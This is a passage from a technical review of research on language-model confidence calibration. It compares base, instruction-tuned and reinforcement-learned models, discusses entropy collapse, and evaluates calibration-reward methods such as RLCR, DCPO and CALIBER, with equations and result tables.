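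The possible reduction in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the incentive weakens quickly as the gap closes. A model with 70% confidence and 68% accuracy could reduce its loss by only about 0.001 per question, compared with 0.023 for the ten-point gap. The argument is therefore strong evidence that base models should be roughly calibrated, but only weak evidence that their calibration should be perfect.

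### The model must be able to predict its own answer

A language model has no setting for the total probability of "Paris". It writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over the probabilities of successive tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues derive how each one must change:

$$p_\tau(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

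Here $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end up in the largest group, given the text up to and including the token $z_i$.

In the example with a factor of 0.64, suppose the favourite answer is Paris. If the response starts with "Paris", the answer will be Paris, so $g_1 = 1$ and the probability of that token falls by about 14% after rescaling. If it starts with "Rome", $g_1 = 0$ and the token's probability rises by a third. If it starts with "The", the chance of ending at Paris is still 0.7, so the token's probability does not change, and the model makes the adjustment later in the sentence.

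To make the adjustment, the model needs $c$ before it writes anything and $g_i$ at each token. Both describe its own behaviour, so it needs a good estimate of how often it will answer "Paris", but not of whether that answer is right. This estimate is easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a problem that takes a page of algebra, it may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence in full. They also prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from $c$ and $g_i$, so the adjustment is easy to represent, but a model may still not learn it in training. They therefore assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this assumption, and Nakkiran and colleagues present their overall claim as a heuristic.

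Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that the pretraining data is broad enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They need this assumption because their theorem concerns calibration on the distribution of text that the model trained on, and nobody pretrains a model only on trivia or school maths. The assumption is plausible for ordinary questions but less so for TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where they say that miscalibration would be consistent with their theory. A base model's confidence tracks what people write, and people often write false answers to such questions.

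The theory also has to account for image classifiers, which learn from the same kind of loss but are often overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found in 2017. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise. By then, the model is no longer near the optimum that calibration requires.

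### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt included five examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

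Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. The sentence result is stronger evidence because the examples in those prompts deliberately varied the phrasing, so the model had to spread its probability over many wordings. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Among base models answering directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. The theory allows for this because a small model that gets few questions right can still predict what it will answer. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

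Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. This is consistent with the theory, which applies only to training with a proper loss, such as pretraining or SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise other objectives. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu et al., 2026) attributes the miscalibration from RLVR to a reward that does not penalise confident mistakes.

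Comparing finished instruction-tuned models with their base versions can't show which stage of post-training harmed calibration, so Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with SFT on instructions, and a version with the same kind of SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. All three share the same architecture and pretraining, which makes this comparison far cleaner than one between Llama and Qwen. But it covers only one 7-billion-parameter lineage, and it doesn't show how rewarding correct answers would affect calibration.

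*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the other stages. On TriviaQA, every post-training method it examined impaired the calibration of Olmo2, an open model with released checkpoints from different points in post-training. Part of the disagreement may come from its confidence signal, the average probability of the tokens in the response. Routine words dominate this average, as they do mean trace entropy, so training that makes a model's phrasing more uniform could raise the average without changing how often the model gives each answer, and therefore without changing its semantic confidence.

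Phrasing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Tan and colleagues also found a lower ECE when they kept the responses fixed and changed only the model scoring them. They fed an instruction-tuned model's answers to its base version and used the base version's token probabilities as the confidence. The accuracy stayed the same, so only the probabilities could change the ECE. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo2 7B.

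The base probabilities were much less accurate on other datasets. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ECE of the three models fell from between 0.44 and 0.56 to between 0.23 and 0.32, a large improvement that still leaves serious overconfidence. The base models were judging another model's answers here, which the theory of semantic calibration does not cover, but the results are still a reason not to assume that base probabilities are reliable everywhere.

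### Why reasoning breaks the condition

A chain of thought helps on hard problems because the model generally can't predict its final answer before working through them. In this case the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, because without an early estimate of the answer, the model can't shift probability towards or away from it as it writes.

Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned through the maths problems, because they were underconfident, but they were well calibrated when they had to answer the same kinds of problem immediately. Suppose that 60% of the 50 sampled traces for a GSM8K problem reach the right answer, and that the wrong traces scatter over many different numbers. The right answer is then easily the most common one. If the same happens on almost every problem, the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%, while the semantic confidence is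 only 60%.

The underconfidence therefore appears only when the most common answer is taken as the prediction. A user who draws a single trace in this example has a 60% chance of getting the right answer, which is exactly the semantic confidence.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. So reasoning has no fixed effect on calibration, and whether a model is underconfident or overconfident can depend on how hard the questions are.

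Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition more directly with a probe. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each, known as a LoRA adapter, to output the model's own distribution of final answers as soon as it received a GSM8K question. For a model that reasons, the adapter has to skip the working and state where it would have led. The probe's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction $p_\phi$:

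$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_x \,\|\, p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

A low score means the model can easily learn to predict its own answers. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answers, so the probe can forecast calibration without grading any answers.

Across the 15 combinations of five model sizes and three response styles, models were well calibrated when their scores were low and poorly calibrated when their scores were high. But almost all the high scores came from chain of thought, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and direct answers. The exception, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences, is more informative because it had a high score and was poorly calibrated without any reasoning.

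### Instruction tuning and the chat format

People normally use an instruction-tuned model through a chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked whether the tuning or the format causes the overconfidence. They tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The table gives the ECE.

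| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE by an average of 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more than that improvement justified. The effect ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma. Each company tunes its models differently, and we can't tell from this experiment which part of the tuning matters.

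The advantage of base models also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the base models were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39, and the instruction-tuned models were worse, at 0.61 in the chat format. Pretraining doesn't specifically train a model to write a percentage that matches its token probabilities.

Another of their measures shows that a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence says little about which answers are correct. They gave the model each of the four options in turn, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an excellent ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Since one option in four is correct, assigning 25% to every option would give a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. So this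 base model was well calibrated on the task but had almost no ability to tell right options from wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but its Brier score was 0.099, which is possible only if it generally gave correct options higher confidence than incorrect ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in their own answers. They put the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's part, by 16 percentage points with the "true" probability, 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". A smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The extra confidence worsened calibration. Moving the answer to the user's part lowered the average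 ECE for stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43.

The researchers call this an ownership bias. In the multiple-choice version, though, they put each of the four options in the model's part of the prompt, including ones it would never have chosen. The prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The researchers measured the effect of attributing an answer to the model, and a model's confidence in answers it actually selected could follow a different pattern. Part of a measured gap between base and post-trained models can therefore come from the layout of the prompt.

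### How far this contradicts the emergence claim

Sharma and Chopra deny in their abstract that pretrained models have the property they describe. That claim is hard to maintain for confidence in general, because base models of many sizes, from several developers, have semantic confidence that matches their accuracy when they answer directly.

Their narrower claim, that mean trace entropy separates correct from incorrect traces only after such training, is compatible with these results. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of semantic confidence, not how well token entropy separates correct from incorrect traces.

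If a calibrated model's confidence varies from question to question, it also discriminates between right and wrong answers. For example, a calibrated model with 90% confidence on half of its questions and 30% on the rest gets 60% right overall. The high-confidence half contains three quarters of its right answers but only one eighth of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. A base model like this separates right answers from wrong ones quite well before any post-training, at least across questions.

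The two studies also tested models under very different conditions. The evidence that base models are calibrated is strongest for short, direct answers, while Sharma and Chopra's models reasoned through competition maths and graduate-level science. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence in base models that reason, but this doesn't show how well the entropy of those models' traces separates right answers from wrong ones.

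## How reinforcement learning on correct answers changes confidence

Suppose a model meets many questions of one type and can't tell them apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to A, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, for the same reason that base models can be calibrated. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer maximises expected accuracy instead. A model that samples A with probability $p$ has an expected accuracy of

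$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Accuracy is highest at $p = 1$. Moving $p$ from 0.7 to 1 raises accuracy from 58% to 70%, which is what the training is meant to do. But the model now gives A a probability of 1 and is right only 70% of the time.

Discrimination also gets worse in this example. At $p = 0.7$, the A answers have a confidence of 0.7 and the B answers 0.3, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67. At $p = 1$, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. A real model answers many types of question, and differences in confidence between them can keep the AUROC above 0.5.

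### What full optimisation would do

Ma and colleagues prove that, for a single question, a policy (the model's distribution over whole traces) can reach the highest possible expected accuracy by putting all its probability on one correct trace. They assume that the reward depends only on correctness, that there is no entropy bonus (an extra reward for spreading probability), and that training reaches the optimum.

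An optimal policy doesn't have to concentrate on a single trace, although the paper says that every optimal policy does. The paper's appendix shows that any distribution over correct traces achieves the same accuracy. If a question has three correct traces, giving each a probability of one third is as accurate as giving one of them a probability of 1.

A policy at this optimum is also always right on the question it was trained on, so its certainty there is justified. It becomes overconfident only if that certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen, because a near-certain policy stays near-certain when a question changes slightly, even though the correct answer may change completely. In the 70/30 example, overconfidence arises without this carryover because the model can't tell the questions apart.

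### Entropy collapse

If spreading probability over several correct traces is just as good, why would training concentrate it? One reason lies in the updates. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, work out the gradient for a model choosing among a fixed list of options, and the same formula applies to a list of traces. With $\pi_i$ the probability of option $i$, $z_i$ its raw score, $r_i$ its reward and $J$ the average reward,

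$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Among correct traces, the more likely ones get larger increases in their logits. Suppose two correct traces have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.2, so $J = 0.8$. The gradients with respect to their logits are 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.641, 0.197 and 0.161. The rarer correct trace becomes slightly less likely even though it received full reward.

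The entropy of this distribution falls from 1.37 to 1.30 bits. For small updates $\Delta z$, the change in entropy (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit) is

$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_\pi(\log \pi,\, \Delta z)$$

Entropy therefore falls when updates tend to raise the scores of options that are already likely, and rises when they favour unlikely ones. It usually falls in a model that is mostly right. Researchers call a steep fall entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse it through a similar covariance in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

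Lower entropy doesn't by itself remove discrimination. Halving the mean entropy of every trace, for example, would leave AUROC and Cohen's d unchanged.

### A GRPO run on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, with GRPO on maths problems. They used groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Over about 120 steps, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

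These figures are probably per-token averages, not the products in Ma and colleagues' definition, because a product of 0.88 over a thousand tokens would require an average token probability of about 0.9999. If they are averages, the typical token's surprise fell from about 0.18 bits to about 0.03, which fits entropy collapse.

To measure overconfidence, Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME 2024, and from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five maths benchmarks. (They give the second pair as AIME 2024 results in the text, but it matches the five-benchmark average in their results.) Over the same run, ECE on AIME 2024 fell from 0.461 to 0.370, and accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%.

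These figures don't fit together well. PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger, yet the trained model has a PCE of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370. Ma and colleagues must have computed the two in different ways. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 15 points and mean confidence by about 10, so the gap between them should have narrowed from about 0.60 to 0.55. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, but the reported 0.370 is, which suggests that the confidence and ECE figures describe different sets of traces. The run is good evidence that GRPO makes confidence higher and more uniform, but weaker evidence that calibration got worse overall.

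### Comparisons with SFT and DPO

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

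| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT, GRPO and DPO all lowered ECE, and SFT did best on both ECE and AUROC. GRPO barely changed AUROC, and only DPO lowered it, most on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. They attribute the lower ECE after these two methods to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays just as extreme.

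The starting model, whose last training stage was reportedly GRPO, already had confidence near 0 or 1 for most answers. One test used a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because few answers had a confidence in between. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

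The SFT result should be read with some caution because the training data included questions about whether an answer was correct. SFT on those questions trains the model to match its probability of "Yes" to the rate of correct answers. GRPO on the same questions rewards whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more often right, as in the 70/30 example, so it pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with GRPO on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 training examples per task. It measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". On the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA, SFT reduced the largest model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, while GRPO reduced it only to 0.148. GRPO gave higher accuracy,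 83.8% compared with 81.3% for SFT.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the models before training. In 95% to nearly 100% of these answers, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Rewarding correct answers can't favour moderate confidence if the model almost never produces it.

They then replaced the reasoning in a trace with reasoning from another example that led to a different decision. The model changed its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence in the new decision was again close to 1. So the decision token mostly restates a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the text implies that conclusion, and any doubt about the conclusion itself would have to appear earlier in the trace.

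The SFT models answered directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so some of the difference in ECE may come from measuring confidence after a chain of reasoning rather than from the training method.

### Calibration can worsen while discrimination improves

Imagine a model that answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Before training, it has 80% confidence on the easy ones and gets 80 right, and it has 40% confidence on the hard ones and gets 40 right. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is about 0.71. After training, its confidence is 99% on the easy questions and 90% on the hard ones. It now gets 90 easy questions right but still only 40 hard ones. The ECE has risen to

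$$0.5 \times (0.99 - 0.90) + 0.5 \times (0.90 - 0.40) = 0.295$$

But the AUROC has also risen, to about 0.77. The easy questions still have higher confidence, and they now account for a smaller share of the mistakes.

Ma and colleagues' results for code show this pattern. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, GRPO raised PCE from 0.397 to 0.411 and AUROC from 0.659 to 0.788. Both measures also rose on LiveCodeBench v5 and on HumanEval+, another programming benchmark. AUROC rose on one of the five maths benchmarks and fell on the other four. As before, the PCE values are problematic because some exceed the ECE.

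Two further studies include a model trained only on correctness as a baseline and measure the confidence it states in words. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on BigMathDigits, a set of maths problems with numerical answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight sets of general questions. The table shows the effects of correctness-only reinforcement learning in each study. The averages for Ma and colleagues are calculated from their results on individual benchmarks, because two of their published averages don't match those results.

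| Study | Confidence signal | Test questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Token probabilities | Five maths benchmarks | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | Verbalised | Five maths benchmarks | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Xie and colleagues | Probability of label or "Yes" | Seven tasks | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
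| Yaldiz and colleagues, 8B | Probability of decision token | CommonsenseQA | 0.168 → 0.148 | Not given |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Verbalised | BigMathDigits | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Verbalised | BigMathDigits | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| Wang and colleagues | Verbalised | Eight maths benchmarks | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues | Verbalised | Eight general benchmarks | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |

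ECE fell in five of the eight rows, so this training does not always worsen calibration as measured by ECE. Across the studies, the models remain overconfident, and gains in accuracy account for much of any improvement in ECE.

AUROC changed little in most rows, and the large drops were all in verbalised confidence. In Ma and colleagues' run, token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well after GRPO (AUROC 0.749), while the model's verbalised confidence was close to chance (0.532).

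None of these comparisons starts from a purely pretrained model. The Qwen3 models had already been through post-training and started out overconfident, so the table can't show a well-calibrated base model losing its calibration through reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show reinforcement learning creating discrimination, since token probabilities already had an AUROC of about 0.78 before Ma and colleagues' GRPO run.

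### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Can a developer fix overconfidence by adding a calibration term to the reward? Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals pull the model in opposite directions. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence of trace $y$, and let $c$ be the average of $\phi$ over the model's traces for one question. They assume that the model is overconfident, so $c$ exceeds its accuracy, and that

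$$\text{Cov}(R, \phi) > 0$$

This second condition means that, among traces for the same question, the correct ones tend to have higher confidence. It is a form of within-problem discrimination. With $\ell$ the calibration loss, Ma and colleagues find that the inner product of the gradients for accuracy and calibration is

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

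The inner product of the two goals' gradients is computed in a geometry suited to probability distributions. An overconfident model reduces its loss by lowering its confidence $c$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is positive and the inner product is negative. A step that improves one goal therefore worsens the other.

Suppose half of a model's traces have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 30% of the time. Average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.55. The model can lower its average confidence by producing more traces of the second kind, but those are more often wrong.

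The example also exposes a gap in the proof. If the model produced only the less confident traces, its confidence would fall to 0.60 and its accuracy to 0.30. The difference between them would grow from 0.20 to 0.30, so calibration would get worse. Ma and colleagues' derivation treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as fixed, although it changes with the policy. With a squared loss, and with $a$ for accuracy, including that change gives

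$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -2(c - a)\bigl[\text{Cov}(R, \phi) - \text{Var}(R)\bigr]$$

The gradients now conflict only if the covariance is larger than the variance of correctness. In the example, the covariance is 0.0375 and the variance is 0.2475, so the gradients do not conflict, and raising accuracy would reduce the overconfidence. The original result still applies when training moves confidence towards a given accuracy while holding that accuracy fixed.

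The experimental results are also mixed. Ma and colleagues found that adding a calibration term to the reward lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with the same kind of confidence prompt. The difference is about two questions out of 30, and over all five benchmarks the loss was less than one point. Finlay and colleagues, using the same type of reward, saw losses of 0.3 and 0.7 points, and Wang and colleagues saw a gain of about one point on maths. The trade-off between calibration and accuracy may occur in particular training set-ups, but it doesn't seem inevitable.

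### Rewarding the stated confidence

The calibration reward in those experiments comes from reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model states a confidence $c$ after its answer. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for one answer. In the 70/30 example, the model still maximizes its expected reward by always answering A, but now it must also state a confidence of 0.7. The model can therefore learn to always give the same answer while its stated confidence stays calibrated.

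A model that is right with probability $p$ and states that probability as its confidence has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which still increases with accuracy. However, the incentive to be right shrinks as stated confidence falls. At a stated confidence of $c$, a right answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one, so the difference is 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. This could weaken learning on hard questions, where low confidence is appropriate.

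In Finlay and colleagues' tests, RLCR improved both calibration and how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. With RLCR, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.092, compared with 0.211 after correctness-only training, and an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.502. The larger model had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.807.

Ma and colleagues' own method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), applies separate rewards to separate parts of the trace. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive

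$$-\left|c - \bigl(0.5\,\bar{R} + 0.5\,z\bigr)\right|$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the share of correct answers in the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the target is 0.625 for the right ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones. On AIME 2024, DCPO reached 41.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.188 and an AUROC of 0.914. Plain GRPO, asked to state its confidence, had an ECE of 0.515 and an AUROC of 0.556.

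Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The absolute difference that DCPO uses isn't such a rule, so DCPO's good results don't follow from the proof. If the target were correctness alone, the expected error in the 70/30 example would be $0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$, and the best confidence would be 1. Mixing in the group's accuracy lowers the best confidence to 0.85, still above the true probability of 0.7.

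Even a proper scoring rule can fail inside GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO induces overconfidence for stochastic outcomes, meaning outcomes that involve real chance. The algorithm's division by the standard deviation is enough to cause this. Suppose a model predicts the success of an experiment that works 70% of the time, and that all the predictions in a group lie close to some value $q$. Under the Brier reward, the average pull on $q$ is

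$$0.7 \times 2(1-q) - 0.3 \times 2q = 1.4 - 2q$$

which is zero at $q = 0.7$, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of each pull and leaves only its direction. Successes then pull up and failures pull down with equal strength, for an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ upwards at every value of $q$. The prediction drifts towards 1. Finlay and colleagues left out this division in all their experiments.

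### Confidence before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, the model outputs one confidence level before it reasons and another after it answers. The reward compares the first with the share of the group's answers that are correct, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. The first is compared with the group because the question alone doesn't determine which of the possible reasoning traces the model will produce.

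On BigMathDigits, the second confidence had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.022 and 0.797 for the larger one. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with correctness-only training for the smaller model and 1.6 points lower for the larger. Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same questions, so these figures are probably a little optimistic. When they swapped the two targets, the smaller model did about as well on BigMathDigits but worse on other datasets. Its ECE on SimpleQA, for example, rose from 0.296 to 0.529.

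Another method in their comparison shows how ECE can mislead. It follows an earlier method called CoCA (co-optimised confidence and answers) and has the model state its confidence only before it answers. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it improved ECE from 0.137 to 0.023, almost the best result in the study, but AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.508, which is nearly chance. The training had apparently taught the model to state its average accuracy, 82.8%, for almost every question. Always stating 82.8% would give a Brier score of $0.828 \times 0.172 = 0.142$, and the measured score was 0.143.

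### Teaching a wider range of confidence levels

Reinforcement learning can reward only confidence levels the model already states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three released models, including Qwen3-8B, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Under their gradient formula, if a model states 30% in only one answer out of a thousand, the gradient for that value can't exceed 0.001, however much better 30% would be than 95%.

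They therefore add a stage of SFT, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers from the model. They replace each answer's stated confidence with the average of the share of the 50 that are correct and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. They then draw an equal number of examples for each confidence value. The model learns to state the new confidence on all the examples but imitates the reasoning only in the correct ones.

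Applying CalibSFT before RLCR reduced ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. The other four reinforcement learning methods tested also improved on both measures. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 on the general questions, which differ from its training problems, but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy but less useful for picking out wrong answers.

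### Why taught calibration is not emergent calibration

RLCR, DCPO, CALIBER and CalibSFT all make calibration an explicit training objective. Their success shows that developers can train models to be calibrated, but it isn't evidence that calibration would emerge without that objective.

The evidence on whether calibration emerges comes from the models trained only on correctness. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that calibration does not emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for. The table above supports this for verbalised confidence, which stayed badly calibrated after correctness-only training in every study that measured it. The table doesn't settle whether the same is true of token entropy, because none of these studies used it to rank traces.

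Successful teaching shows that the model had some usable information about whether it would be right, but that information may be mostly about the question. On datasets outside its training, the smaller CALIBER model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after reasoning to a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after reasoning to a wrong one. These changes are small, so much of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones may come from recognising hard questions before it starts to reason.

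## How trace length and hesitant words come to predict errors

Correctness-only training leaves verbalised confidence badly calibrated, but a finished trace contains other signals, such as its length, that are available without prompting the model for them. Devic and colleagues propose that reasoning training makes a model write more when it is unsure, and that the extra text contains forking tokens such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively".

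The emphasis on forking tokens comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to Devic and colleagues, Wang's team found that these tokens are a small minority whose entropy grows during reasoning training. This growth can occur even while average entropy collapses. For example, if ninety routine tokens fall from 0.2 to 0.05 bits each and ten forking tokens rise from 1.5 to 2 bits each, the mean drops from 0.33 to about 0.25 bits.

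### Trace length before and after reasoning training

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions on medicine, science and general knowledge. One prompt asked for confidence as a phrase, another as a number from 0 to 100, and a third as a number for each of five guesses. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all the datasets and prompts. For the last column, they put the two signals on the same scale and added them.

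| Model | Reasoning training | Trace length | Verbalised confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT-32B | SFT on about 1,000 traces | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | SFT on over 100,000 traces | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on traces | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | R1-Distill plus GRPO | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
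| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | SFT on traces | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT on 1.2 million traces | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

Trace length became a better predictor of errors in every reasoning model, improving by up to 0.14, and ended up about as useful as verbalised confidence. The two signals overlap only partly, since adding them together usually predicts errors better than using either one alone.

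Response length predicted errors to some extent even before reasoning training, so Devic and colleagues go too far in describing the signal as absent at that stage. On TriviaQA, length had an AUROC of 0.608 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two of the prompts, and 0.759 with the prompt that asks for five guesses. The length of a five-guess response probably depends on how many guesses the model lists, so the signal may have little to do with reasoning.

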